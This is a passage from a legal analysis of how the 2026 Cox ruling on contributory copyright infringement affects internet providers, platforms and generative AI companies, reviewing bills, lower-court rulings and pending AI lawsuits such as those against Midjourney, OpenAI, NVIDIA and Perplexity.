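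*Cox* makes it harder for Congress to improve the safe harbor by tightening its conditions. The safe harbor is voluntary, so Congress can use it to demand faster takedowns only from companies that still want its protection. If the conditions become too burdensome, a company that thinks it would win a lawsuit without that protection can stop following them. Stricter conditions would therefore work best if Congress also expanded liability or made the conditions mandatory.

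On September 24, members of both parties introduced the DEFEND IP Act in the House and Senate. According to Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren's *Lofgren, Cline, Tillis, Coons, Blackburn, and Schiff Lead Bipartisan Bill* (2026), a copyright owner would need a court order, based on clear evidence, before a provider had to block a foreign piracy site. The provider could choose the least intrusive technical method. Perlmutter had endorsed this general approach in May. In her written statement, *Testimony of Shira Perlmutter* (2026), she explained that a court could order blocking without deciding whether the provider was liable or exposing it to damages.

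As its sponsors describe it, the bill would not change the test for contributory liability. It would also have done little about the infringement in *Cox*, where subscribers sent songs directly from one computer to another. A court might order Cox to block a foreign site that helps people find such files, but Cox would not have to disconnect anyone or pay for what its subscribers had already shared. The bill also would not help a copyright owner deal with an American host that ignores notices.

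Even this more limited measure may not pass. Earlier site-blocking bills failed in 2012 after protests, including a day-long blackout of hundreds of websites. PYMNTS doubted that the new proposal would get a vote, because Senator Thom Tillis, one of its main sponsors, was retiring and the midterm elections left little time. In October, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Insights and Policy Priorities from the Digital Piracy Symposium* (2026) urged both Judiciary Committees to hold hearings on piracy and organized crime and to pass new enforcement tools, while "balancing industry concerns over liability." The letter noted that the United States, unlike most major economies, has no system for court-ordered site blocking, but it did not ask Congress to overturn *Cox*.

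By early December 2026, Congress had not changed the test, and no bill to change it had become prominent in the debate. Ochoa doubts that Congress can agree on legislation that satisfies the major interest groups. Unpassed bills will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors of the DEFEND IP Act would have to start again. The next Congress will also face other copyright questions. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026), from late November, focuses on whether lawmakers will set rules for training AI models on copyrighted works.

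## How courts have applied the test to internet providers, hosts and platforms

Congress has not changed the test, so its meaning depends for now on the lower courts. By early December 2026, they had had about eight months to apply it and had issued few rulings. Copyright owners dropped most of their lawsuits against internet providers. Most of the rulings about platforms came at an early stage, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. No federal appeals court appears to have interpreted the two-route limit yet.

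### Grande

Grande Communications, a Texas internet provider, was in nearly the same position as Cox. The three major record companies sued it in 2017 over subscribers who repeatedly pirated music. In 2022 a federal jury in Austin found it liable for willful contributory infringement of 1,403 recordings, according to Music Business Worldwide's *After Cox ruling, record labels offer to walk away*. The jury awarded $46,766,200, according to Stanford's *UMG Recordings v. Grande Communications Networks, LLC*. That is about $33,333 per recording, more than the $30,000 maximum for infringement that isn't willful.

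The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld the finding of liability in October 2024 but ordered a new trial on damages. It relied on the Fourth Circuit's rule about supplying a known infringer, which the Supreme Court later rejected in *Cox*. Twelve days after that decision, the Supreme Court vacated the Fifth Circuit's judgment in *Grande Communications Networks, LLC v. UMG Recordings, Incorporated* (2026) and sent the case back "for further consideration in light of" *Cox*, without deciding who should win.

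The labels' lawyer, Amstutz (2026), told the Fifth Circuit on July 29 in *Appellees/Cross-Appellants' Supplemental Letter Brief* that *Cox* had eliminated material contribution "as a standalone theory" against internet providers, and that the labels did not intend to litigate the merits any further. The labels had offered to drop the case permanently if each side paid its own costs, but Grande refused. It wants to recover the roughly $4 million it says it spent on a bond to guarantee payment of the award during the appeal.

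The two sides therefore agree about what *Cox* means for Grande but disagree about the bond. The labels want the Fifth Circuit to cancel the trial court's judgment and send the case back, which would leave each side to pay its own appeal costs. Grande wants a judgment in its favor. Grande argued in its *Letter Brief regarding Impact of Supreme Court's Decision* (2026) that the labels could not switch to inducement because they had told the jury that they "don't need to prove inducement or encouragement of infringement." The labels had little reason to pursue inducement in 2022, when an easier claim was enough to win, but that choice left them with almost nothing to argue once *Cox* ruled out the easier claim.

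The Fifth Circuit did not appear to have ruled by early December. Even if Grande wins, the decision might do little to clarify the test, because nobody in the case is defending the old test.

### Verizon, Altice and RCN

The labels sought even more money in two other cases. In July 2024 they sued Verizon for more than $2.6 billion, alleging that it had ignored hundreds of thousands of infringement notices. More than 500 of its subscribers had drawn over 100 notices each, according to TorrentFreak's *Record Labels Drop Piracy Lawsuits Against Altice and Verizon*. A similar suit against Altice USA, now called Optimum, sought about $1.6 billion. Both cases were on hold while the Supreme Court considered *Cox*.

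On April 22, four weeks after the decision, the parties in the labels' suits against Verizon and Optimum told the judges that they had settled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Labels Drop Copyright Suits Against Verizon, Optimum After Cox Ruling* (2026). They agreed to dismiss the claims with prejudice, which means the labels cannot bring them again.

No judge decided whether Verizon or Altice was liable, so the two cases are not precedents, but they are good evidence of how experienced lawyers read *Cox*. The labels had limited their claims against Cox to subscribers with three or more notices, and they could have argued that 100 notices about one subscriber proved something more. They gave up claims for about $4.2 billion without testing that argument.

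RCN, which belongs to the same group as Grande, calls its case the last of its kind. The labels sued it in New Jersey in 2019. Van der Sar reports in *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit* that, around the beginning of September 2026, RCN asked the court to reconsider a 2020 order and dismiss the suit, which it described as "virtually identical" to the one against Cox. RCN pointed out that film companies had dropped a nearly identical lawsuit against it in the spring. A case against another provider, WideOpenWest, had ended a month later. Grande's appeal is technically still open, but RCN is right that the labels have stopped pursuing the claim there.

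The New Jersey case has made little progress for years. In May 2022 a magistrate judge halted depositions until the two sides resolved a dispute over documents, which continues despite at least 20 letters to the court. RCN claims that the labels sued to gain leverage in settlement talks with Grande, and that they are continuing the case in the hope that RCN will pay to end the document dispute. The labels had not responded when Van der Sar reported the motion.

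The labels' contributory claim against RCN should fail unless they have found evidence that RCN encouraged piracy. Their vicarious claim is less certain to fail, because RCN relies on the Fourth Circuit's ruling about Cox's flat monthly fee, and that ruling does not bind courts in New Jersey. RCN will probably win on this claim too, because the ruling's reasoning is strong, but the judge has more freedom to disagree. There was no sign of a decision by early December.

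### Grecco v. Twitter

The best-known attempt to limit *Cox* came six days after the decision. The photographer Michael Grecco's company alleged that Twitter, now called X, had ignored takedown notices for 111 works that users had posted without permission. Twitter asked for judgment on the pleadings, arguing that it should win even if everything in the complaint was true. On March 31, Judge Frimpong of the federal trial court in Los Angeles let the case continue, except for the claims over 38 works, which Grecco had filed too late.

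The judge in Grecco's suit against Twitter applied the old test, according to *Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony?* (Goldman, 2026). In her view, Twitter materially contributed to the infringement because it allegedly knew about specific infringing photographs and could have taken the simple measure of removing them. She rejected inducement, writing that "the failure to remove does not speak to an objective to promote." She distinguished *Cox* in a footnote because Grecco's notices had identified the infringing material, Twitter had done nothing to remove it, and Grecco had alleged willful infringement.

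The first reason does not distinguish the two cases, because the notices Cox received were also specific. Goodwin's *Supreme Court Scales Back Copyright Contributory Liability for Online Services* (2026) stresses that the Supreme Court found no liability even though those notices identified subscribers by their IP addresses.

Grecco's lawyers could make a better argument from timing. Thomas wrote that knowing a service "will be used to infringe" is not enough, but that phrase refers to future infringement, and Twitter allegedly knew about photographs that were still on display when the notices arrived. However, Thomas also wrote that intent "can be shown only" by the two routes, and that sentence has no exception for infringement a provider can see.

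Frimpong's second reason, that Twitter did nothing, has some supporters. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) reads the footnote as contrasting Twitter with Cox, which had at least tried to discourage infringement, and concludes that *Cox* doesn't protect willful blindness to specific infringement. But Thomas mentioned Cox's warnings and suspensions only to explain why Cox had not induced infringement. Grande Communications told the Fifth Circuit that warnings matter only to the question of inducement, and that a provider need not show it discouraged infringement. Grande has an obvious interest in this reading, but it is the better one. Treating inaction as enough for liability would also contradict footnote 12 of *Grokster*, which Thomas quoted.

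The allegation of willfulness adds even less. Goldman notes that the judge did not explain how Twitter had acted willfully, beyond repeating Grecco's claims. Cox won even though the jury had found its infringement willful.

The contributory claim should have failed on the judge's own findings, because she had ruled out inducement and Twitter plainly has substantial lawful uses. Goldman thinks she had probably written most of the opinion before the Supreme Court ruled and took the easiest way to issue it without rewriting. He also wonders whether she was implicitly distinguishing hosting from internet access. That distinction would have been more sensible, since Twitter can delete one photograph without affecting anything else. But the majority's rule covers any provider of a service.

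The direct and vicarious claims also survived. The direct claim depends on treating Twitter's failure to remove the photographs as its own act of displaying them. Goldman notes that in June another federal court in California rejected a similar argument in *Art Records v. YouTube*. The plaintiff in that case claimed that YouTube had refused takedown requests while controlling whether the videos stayed up.

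X also cited *Cox* in a much larger case, a $250 million suit that music publishers brought in Tennessee. In July the two sides agreed to end that suit and X's antitrust case against the publishers, according to The News International's *Musk's X and Major Labels end multi-million-dollar music copyright dispute* (2026). Both dismissals are permanent, so the publishers' case will not resolve how *Cox* applies to a platform that ignores takedown notices.

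### eBay and YouTube

Two later rulings from the Los Angeles court applied the new test as Thomas wrote it. A music copyright owner named Lee, who had no lawyer, complained that sellers on eBay were offering karaoke machines loaded with infringing songs. Goldman's *eBay Defeats Contributory Copyright Claim* explains that eBay had apparently taken down the listings Lee reported. Lee also wanted eBay to keep them from reappearing.

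The court dismissed Lee's claims against eBay on July 9. It held that knowingly leaving infringing listings up is not inducement, even if the marketplace could remove them. He had also not alleged that eBay lacked substantial lawful uses, and Goldman doubts that anyone could.

On August 5, the court dismissed Lee's claims against Google and YouTube. He had alleged that they "knowingly allowed certain infringing videos to remain" and kept making money from them. Grecco's allegations against Twitter were similar, but Lee's claim failed because he had not described any specific act of encouragement, such as advertising YouTube for an infringing use. Grecco had a lawyer and documented his notices in detail, but under *Cox* better notices would only have helped Lee prove knowledge, so they do not explain the different results.

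These rulings follow *Cox* more closely than Frimpong's does, but the cases were also easy. Goldman doubts that Lee's claims against eBay would have succeeded under the old law, since courts had routinely rejected demands that a platform keep removed material from coming back. He thinks the main difference is that such claims are now cheaper to defend. Before *Cox*, eBay might have had to gather evidence and litigate the safe harbor to win, whereas now it can get such a claim dismissed at the start. Goldman also warns that this was not the "full-scale assault" on the new standard that he expects from better-funded copyright owners.

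The courts disagreed more about vicarious liability. In Lee's case, the court found that eBay's ability to remove a listing did not prove that it could stop sellers from infringing, and that Lee had not shown that his songs drew users to YouTube. In Grecco's case, the court found that the power to take down a photograph was enough control, and it did not yet require him to explain how the photographs attracted anyone. The court in Lee's case did not discuss eBay's sales commissions, which resemble the department store's percentage of pirated record sales.

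### The Tesla repost

On September 2, another judge of the same court let a contributory claim proceed against Tesla, which was not running a platform. James Quilici, who also had no lawyer, owned the copyright in a drone video. An X user posted the video without permission, crediting the source and adding a caption about Tesla's new diner. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, then reposted it with a comment about opening more diners. Quilici complained to Tesla the same day and sent a formal removal request in November 2025.

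*Tesla loses bid to dismiss copyright claim over Musk repost on X* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Tesla suggested the account was Musk's own. Judge Staton found it plausible that Musk was acting for the company, because he routinely used the account for Tesla's announcements and Tesla had not distanced itself from the post. She also accepted that reposting an infringing video can be a material contribution to the infringement.

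The ruling uses the old test's language of material contribution, but it is weaker evidence of resistance to *Cox* than *Grecco* is. Thomas stated his rule for service providers, and X, not Tesla, provided the service here. Tesla's alleged role was to spread one video that its chief executive had chosen. It is unclear whether the two-route limit applies to that role. If it does, only inducement remains, because a person who reposts a video has no service that could be tailored to infringement.

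The federal courts in the western states may be keeping the old test for such defendants. In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *17.21 Secondary Liability*, gained a comment that *Cox* "clarified the contributory infringement standard for service providers." The instruction itself still covers a defendant who "knew or had reason to know" of infringement and intentionally and materially contributed to it. That wording could be appropriate in a case like Quilici's, if *Cox* does not apply to it. A judge who used it in a case against a host or an internet provider, without explaining the two routes, would risk reversal.

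### DISH v. Virtual Systems

The facts that best fit inducement come from DISH Network's 2024 suit against the Ukrainian hosting provider Virtual Systems and its owner, though the judge did not need to decide whether inducement had occurred. DISH, a pay-television company, alleged that pirate services were streaming its programs from Virtual Systems' servers and that Virtual Systems had ignored more than 500 takedown notices. Virtual Systems had advertised its hosting as "DMCA Ignored."

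The defendants did not respond to DISH's lawsuit, so in November 2025 the court entered a default judgment of $41.85 million, treating DISH's factual allegations as true without a trial. The owner appealed too late, and the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal in January. In April the defendants asked the trial court in Seattle to set the judgment aside, arguing that *Cox* had undermined the finding of liability.

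In November 2026, Judge Rothstein refused to let the hosting provider Virtual Systems use *Cox* to escape a $42 million judgment, Van der Sar reports in *Judge Won't Let 'DMCA-Ignored' Host Use Cox Ruling to Escape $42m Judgment*. Two of her reasons were procedural. The defendants had waited over five months to file their motion without explaining why, and courts rarely reopen a finished case just because the law has changed. Grande could benefit from *Cox* because its case was still under review when the Supreme Court ruled, whereas Virtual Systems had let its chance to appeal expire.

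Her third reason concerned the merits, but not the two-route test. The judgment also rested on vicarious liability, which *Cox* did not change, so it would stand however much the Supreme Court had narrowed contributory liability. But the original finding of vicarious liability came from uncontested allegations, so it offers little guidance for cases in which a host defends itself.

If the judge had reached inducement, DISH would have had a good argument. The slogan "DMCA Ignored" resembles Justice Sotomayor's example of a service advertised as "infringement friendly." DISH told the court that the defendant used the slogan to attract pirate streaming services. The defendant admits using the phrase in some past marketing for servers in Ukraine, but it denies that this was its policy and argues that American takedown procedures do not automatically apply abroad.

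That defense has some merit, because a host outside the United States may lawfully decline to follow an American procedure, and a customer might want such a host for reasons other than piracy. But the company's other statements make the defense less believable. On its website, the company still welcomes services that stream television over the internet, and describes Ukraine as "much more tolerant to copyright breaches." A jury that saw both statements could reasonably find that the company was encouraging customers to infringe.

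### Rub's forecast

In the weeks after *Cox*, Rub predicted that its effect would be "significantly more modest" than it looked, because lower courts would find ways around it. He based this partly on how rarely the Supreme Court decides a major case on secondary copyright liability. It has done so only in 1984, 2005 and 2026, and lower courts shape the law in between. The cases so far give his prediction mixed support.

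| Case | Stage | Position in early December 2026 | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *UMG v. Grande* | Appeal after a jury verdict | Pending | Labels concede that *Cox* ended their theory |
| Verizon and Altice suits | On hold before trial | Dropped in April | No ruling |
| RCN suit | Before trial | Motion to dismiss apparently pending | No ruling |
| *Grecco v. Twitter* | Judgment on the pleadings | Claims survive for 73 works | Old material contribution test |
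| *Lee v. SBS* (eBay and YouTube) | Motions to dismiss | Claims dismissed | Neither route alleged |
| *Quilici v. Tesla* | Motion to dismiss | Claim survives | Material contribution by reposting |
| *DISH v. Virtual Systems* | After a default judgment | $41.85 million judgment stands | Delay, finality and vicarious liability |

The forecast looks wrong so far for access providers. No court has needed to find a way around *Cox*, because the labels have mostly stopped pursuing claims against them. Rub suggested that judges could limit the decision to a passive provider with "no specific knowledge" that took some steps against infringement, though he acknowledged that the majority's broad wording makes this difficult. But Cox did know which accounts people had used to infringe, so this reading would limit the decision to facts that the case did not involve.

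His boldest suggestion was that courts might follow Sotomayor's opinion instead of the majority's, much as they had relied on Justice Scalia's dissent after *Aereo*. The comparison is weak because the *Aereo* majority did not address the rule that Scalia defended, which left lower courts free to keep it, while the *Cox* majority expressly adopted the limit that Sotomayor opposed.

Rub thought it most likely that courts would expand related doctrines, and this prediction has more support. Frimpong accepted a broad theory of direct liability against Twitter, and the judge in *DISH* left the judgment in place because vicarious liability was enough to support it. But vicarious liability already supported that judgment before *Cox*, so *DISH* is not really a workaround. The *Art Records* and Lee rulings show that judges do not always expand other doctrines to help a copyright owner who can't prove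 contributory liability.

He also expected some judges to find inducement in a wider range of conduct, but that had not happened in the platform cases. In the cases against Twitter, eBay and YouTube, the court each time concluded that leaving infringing material online could not amount to inducement. Even Frimpong, who was willing to distinguish *Cox*, would not treat Twitter's inaction as encouragement.

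An appeals court could resolve some of these disagreements, but probably not soon. The Fifth Circuit may be the first to apply *Cox*, in a case where the plaintiffs have already conceded the main point. The harder questions about hosts are before courts in California, where the Ninth Circuit would have to reconsider the "simple measures" standard from *Perfect 10*. Twitter usually could not appeal a ruling like Frimpong's until the trial court finished the case.

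## The test applied to generative AI

Platforms such as X and YouTube mostly show what their users post, while a generative AI system produces a new image or text each time someone uses it. Courts therefore first have to decide who did the copying. The issue will come up often, since copyright owners have filed roughly 100 lawsuits against AI developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Supreme Court's Cox Ruling Reshapes Copyright Fight*.

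### Who makes the copy

Disney and Universal sued the image company Midjourney on June 11, 2025. *Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney* (Radel-Cormann, 2025) describes one of their examples, in which a user types "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie" and Midjourney's model produces a picture of the *Star Wars* character. If the picture infringes, the direct infringer could be the user, Midjourney or both.

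If Midjourney made the copy, the studios do not have to prove intent, and *Cox* is irrelevant. If only the user made it, Midjourney can be liable only for the user's infringement. The studios would then need to establish contributory liability in one of the two ways *Cox* allows, or prove vicarious liability. They have claimed both direct and secondary infringement. In Disney and Midjourney's *Joint Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), the studios argue that if Midjourney blames its subscribers, it is "liable anyways as a secondary infringer."

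AI companies answer claims of direct infringement with the volitional-conduct requirement. Their best precedent is the Second Circuit's 2008 decision in *Cablevision*, about a cable company that let customers record programs on its servers and play them back later. The court held that the customer who pressed the button made the recording.

Perplexity runs an "answer engine" that searches the web and writes a reply to the user's question. Perplexity's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Complaint* (2026) argues that entering a prompt is like pressing Cablevision's button, because everything afterwards happens automatically. It adds that choosing which sources the system can use does not make Perplexity the copier, since Cablevision chose the channels and still won.

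This works well when a user asks for a particular article by name, but less well when the user types a few words and the model supplies the rest. A Cablevision customer, by contrast, knew which program she was recording. In a separate suit against the Chinese AI company MiniMax, the studios alleged that MiniMax's pictures often included costumes and accessories "beyond what was specified in the prompt."

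Suppose a user asks a generative model for a space pilot with a tall, hairy friend and gets Chewbacca. It would be odd to say that the user alone copied the character. Direct infringement requires no knowledge, so she could be liable for copying a character she had never heard of, while the company that trained the model on the films would not be.

*Cox* has made this dispute more important. Under the old test, a company that convinced a court that its users did the copying could still be liable for knowingly helping them. Now a company that makes the same argument may defeat the direct claim and leave the copyright owner with a contributory claim that is very hard to prove.

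### Copying to train a model

Many of the lawsuits are about developers copying books, articles or pictures to train their models. The developer does this copying itself, before any user types a prompt, so the claim is for direct infringement, and the main defense is fair use. The *Cox* test does not apply to these claims because it covers only contributory infringement.

A group of authors claims that Meta itself used BitTorrent. MLex noted that this could limit the relevance of *Cox*, where the provider's subscribers had used it. The decision could matter more, MLex added, in cases about what chatbots produce.

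Contributory liability can still arise in a training case if the defendant helped someone else do the copying. Authors have made that claim against NVIDIA, and newspapers tried to make a similar one against Microsoft.

### The claim against OpenAI

The New York Times and other publishers claimed that OpenAI and Microsoft contributed to infringement by users who got ChatGPT to reproduce the publishers' articles. Judge Stein, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, let the claim proceed in April 2025. According to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025), he found that the publishers' examples and "widely publicized" reports made it plausible that users had infringed. That December he let a similar claim by the publisher Ziff Davis proceed under a standard that required only "actual or constructive knowledge" (Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge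 Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim* (2025)).

In June 2026, OpenAI asked Judge Stein to reject these claims because of *Cox*, and the Times dropped its claim against OpenAI that month. In August, Stein dismissed with prejudice the newspapers' material contribution claims against OpenAI and Microsoft over users' infringement, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). Ziff Davis also dropped its claim, though its dismissal was without prejudice for some newer models, including GPT-5. The plaintiffs had agreed to give up the old theory, so Stein did not have to decide whether ChatGPT would fail either part of the new test.

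The Times and the Daily News also wanted to add contributory claims against Microsoft. *US judge spares Microsoft expanded AI infringement claims by newspapers* (Whitford, 2026) reports that they wanted to allege that Microsoft was more deeply involved in training OpenAI's models. On that theory, the direct infringer would be OpenAI, not its users. Stein refused to allow the new claims because the newspapers had not justified making the change so late in the case. His ruling does not mean that *Cox* protects a company that helps another train a model.

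The newspapers' claims of direct infringement continue. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in September, argues that training on their articles was fair use and that Browse, its web-browsing service, also used them lawfully.

The brief also suggests that the abandoned claim would have been hard to prove. OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 in which ChatGPT repeated the publishers' text word for word. In another study, the expert submitted prompts about 710 articles and found no such copying in more than 68,000 answers. Experts for three of the publisher groups used over 250 million prompts and special versions of the models to try to force copying. According to OpenAI, they got the models to reproduce parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of the works.

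These figures come from one side and count only verbatim copying. A low rate does not make those copies lawful. But it would have been very difficult to argue that a service with so little verbatim copying was good for nothing but infringement.

### NVIDIA's scripts

NVIDIA supplies the NeMo Megatron Framework, software that companies use to build and train language models. The authors Abdi Nazemian, Brian Keene and Stewart O'Nan allege that the framework included scripts for downloading a dataset called The Pile and preparing it for training. The Pile allegedly included a collection of about 196,640 books, including theirs. They sued NVIDIA for direct infringement over its own copying, and for contributory infringement over giving customers the scripts.

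In a brief filed nine days after *Cox*, NVIDIA (2026) compared its toolkit with internet access. Customers could use the toolkit to train models on licensed or public-domain text, recognize speech or analyze biological molecules. NVIDIA warned that if providing such a toolkit could create liability, so could providing a cloud platform or any other general-purpose software that a customer might misuse.

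NVIDIA also disputed the authors' account of the scripts. It said that the download function was optional, that customers had to modify a script to use it, and that it worked with any dataset, including a customer's own. NVIDIA added that the authors had not alleged that any customer downloaded The Pile this way.

On May 5, 2026, Judge Tigar of the federal trial court in Oakland let the contributory claim proceed under both routes. He agreed with the authors that tailoring depended on what the scripts could do, not the whole toolkit, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026). The authors alleged that the scripts' only purpose was to speed up infringement. Frankfurt Kurnit notes that the authors had not challenged the rest of the toolkit.

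This was a sensible way to apply the test to a removable feature, because customers could still use the rest of the toolkit if NVIDIA had to withdraw the scripts.

The authors may still have trouble proving that the scripts had no substantial lawful use. If NVIDIA is right that customers could point the scripts at any dataset, they could be useful to someone who used no pirated books. The Pile also contained material outside the disputed collection. NVIDIA argued that it had trained one of its own models on that other material, though Tigar would not accept that claim at this stage.

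His ruling on inducement is more debatable. He held that NVIDIA could have encouraged infringement by writing and distributing code to download copyrighted files, even if it never advertised that use. He was right that *Grokster* does not require advertising. But if supplying a tool counts as encouraging people to use it, the two routes to liability start to overlap, and a company could be liable for inducement just for offering a tool with many lawful uses.

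The better justification is that a script written to fetch one particular dataset is much like instructions, and under *Grokster*, instructing people how to infringe is inducement. NVIDIA had allegedly used The Pile itself, so it would have known what the script was fetching. That reasoning would not apply to a script that only downloads from whatever address a customer enters.

Tigar ruled about a month before the Supreme Court decided *Hikma*. NVIDIA can now cite *Hikma* to argue that encouragement must be clear to the people it is aimed at. The authors can answer that Hikma's statements were vague, whereas NVIDIA allegedly gave its customers working code.

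He dismissed the vicarious claim but let the authors try again. They had shown that NVIDIA controlled its own tools, but not that it could stop customers from getting or using pirated books. They also had not shown that access to The Pile attracted customers.

Tigar had to assume that the authors' allegations were true, so he did not decide whether the scripts worked as the authors described. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the two sides until February 12, 2027, to gather evidence. The authors will need to prove what the scripts did and that customers used them to infringe. If a court decides that downloading The Pile to train a model was fair use, those customers did not infringe and NVIDIA could not be liable for helping them.

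### Advertising with other people's characters

The clearest allegations of inducement against an AI company so far are about MiniMax's advertising for Hailuo AI, a service that generates pictures and short videos from users' descriptions. MiniMax markets it as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket." Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. alleged that MiniMax advertised the service on WeChat, TikTok and Instagram with AI-generated pictures of their superheroes, and that it paid Instagram users to show off the characters Hailuo could produce.

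In April, Nanonoble, a Singapore company that the studios sued together with MiniMax's Shanghai company, cited *Cox* when it asked the federal court in Los Angeles to dismiss the contributory claim. The court refused in May, holding that the alleged advertising was an affirmative step to induce infringement (Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026)). It also let the studios' direct claims proceed, so they can argue both that MiniMax itself infringed and that it is liable for its users' infringement.

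That ruling is clearly consistent with *Cox*. A company that advertises with a famous superhero tells customers that they can make pictures of that superhero, and most customers have no permission to do so. The slogan alone would not be enough, because people can also use a pocket film studio to make films about their own characters.

Midjourney's case before another judge in the same court, John Kronstadt, is closer. In July 2026 Midjourney asked for judgment on the pleadings on the contributory claim, arguing that there was no evidence it had displayed copyrighted material or encouraged users to produce any, according to Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026).

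The studios replied in August that their complaints were "replete with allegations showing Midjourney's intent to facilitate widespread copyright infringement" (MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026)). They also argued that Midjourney was misreading *Cox*, which still allows claims that a company intentionally promoted infringement. They added that Midjourney's motion didn't address their theory of vicarious liability.

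Later that month, Midjourney replied that the studios had combined unsupported conclusions, unreasonable inferences and the conduct of third parties, and that even together these did not amount to "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement (MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026)).

The studios are right about the law, but the word "facilitate" will not help them much. Under *Cox*, making infringement easy without encouraging it is not inducement. Their case would resemble the one against MiniMax if they can point to characters that Midjourney itself used to attract subscribers. If they can point only to pictures that users made and shared, Midjourney has a good argument that other people's conduct doesn't show what it intended. A company that chose users' infringing pictures for its own promotions would be in a much worse position.

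The motion was still pending in mid-October, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026), and Kronstadt does not appear to have ruled by early December. If Midjourney won the motion, the studios' direct claims would still continue. On September 29, a magistrate judge approved an agreement that requires Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers and experts a complete copy of the image and video data it used to train several versions of its models.

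### "Skip the links"

CNN sued Perplexity in New York in May 2026. Its complaint quotes a Perplexity promotion from August 2024 that invited users to "Skip the links" (CNN (2026)). CNN argues that Perplexity designed its answer engine to encourage infringement and promotes the engine as a source of CNN's content.

Perplexity asked the court on August 21 to dismiss several of the claims, including those over its answers, but not CNN's claim that Perplexity copied CNN's articles into databases. That claim concerns Perplexity's own conduct, so *Cox* would not help Perplexity defeat it.

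Perplexity says "Skip the links" means only that users can get the facts without reading every source. It gives a similar explanation for advertising the "deeper sourcing" in its paid plans. On whether its service is tailored to infringement, it points to examples in CNN's complaint of questions that had nothing to do with copying articles.

Perplexity should probably win on both routes. A summary can keep readers away from CNN's website without copying anything that copyright protects, because no one owns the facts in a news story. The slogan is probably too vague to count as encouragement under *Hikma*, because it doesn't offer a copied article, though it could appeal to someone who wants one.

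But Perplexity goes too far when it argues that only advertisements expressly promoting infringement can count. Tigar rejected much the same argument from NVIDIA. An advertisement that offered the full text of subscription-only articles would be clear enough without mentioning copyright.

CNN also has to show that someone else infringed. It listed nearly 20,000 works but gave specific examples for only seven, and Perplexity says CNN's side probably generated those itself. If a CNN lawyer asks for a copy of a CNN article, that shows what the system can do, but it isn't an infringement by a member of the public. A direct claim doesn't require another infringer, which is another reason it matters who makes the copy. No ruling on Perplexity's motion had appeared by early December.

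### A general-purpose model under the two routes

A general-purpose model will almost always pass the tailoring test. Suppose an image service produces 10 million pictures a month, and 400,000 of them infringe the copyright in a film character. The other 96 percent include advertisements, greeting cards and illustrations of users' own stories. Even if half the pictures infringed, the service would still be capable of substantial lawful uses.

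Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Cox Communications decision continues to wipe out contributory infringement claims in lawsuits* (2026) predicts that such uses "will almost certainly defeat" a tailoring claim. That seems right for a service as a whole, but the NVIDIA ruling shows that the outcome may differ for a separate tool. It might also differ for a small model trained only to produce new scenes with one studio's characters.

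For most AI companies, a contributory claim will depend on whether the company induced infringement. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability In Cox* (2026) advises that the important evidence will be how a company markets and designs its product and what it says internally. Marketing is stronger evidence than internal messages because it can show encouragement directly, while internal messages mainly help to show why a company did something.

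Design evidence is harder to interpret. A model that can draw Chewbacca was probably trained on pictures of him, but the developer may have wanted it to learn about fur, lighting and faces. Training on those pictures may be direct infringement, but it is weak evidence that the developer wanted users to infringe. A menu that let users choose Chewbacca from a list of film characters would be much stronger evidence.

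A company that blocks nudity but not film characters can evidently filter some content and has chosen not to filter the characters. Under footnote 12 of *Grokster*, that choice can support other evidence of intent but cannot prove intent by itself. If the company had blocked the characters and then advertised that it had stopped, the advertisement could count as encouraging infringement.

Filters can help a company's defense, as Cox's warnings did, because they suggest that it did not intend to encourage infringement. OpenAI, for example, says it trains its models to refuse requests to reproduce old news articles. But a filter would not excuse an advertisement like the ones MiniMax allegedly ran.

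### Is a model like an internet connection?

AI companies have some good reasons to compare themselves with Cox. They offer one service to everyone, it responds automatically, and they cannot predict what each customer will request. The comparison is strongest when a model copies something that neither the developer nor the user wanted it to copy. Mann expects *Cox* to come up in disputes about AI systems that behave in ways no one designed them to.

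But Cox only carried songs that its subscribers already had or got from each other. A person who asks Midjourney for a picture of Chewbacca may have only the character's name, and the model supplies the picture. In that respect an AI company looks more like Kalem, which supplied the *Ben-Hur* film itself, than like Cox or Sony.

An AI company also has more precise ways to prevent infringement than Cox did, since it can refuse to draw one character and continue to serve the same customer. Its filters can mistakenly block a lawful parody or miss a prompt that describes Chewbacca without naming him. Still, the strongest practical argument for protecting Cox was that it could not stop infringement without stopping lawful use, and that argument applies only partly to an AI company.

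If a court decides that the user alone made the picture, the two-route rule still applies despite these differences. Even *Kalem* does not help the copyright owner much here, because the company in that case had also advertised the infringing use.

The differences matter more in deciding whether the company is a direct infringer. Unlike an internet provider, which doesn't choose what is in the files it carries, an AI company chooses the training data and builds the system that turns a short request into a detailed picture. Those are good reasons to treat it as at least one of the parties that made the copy. If courts instead extend *Cablevision* to every prompt, a company could sell pictures of famous characters and avoid direct and contributory liability, as long as it never encouraged anyone to ask for them.
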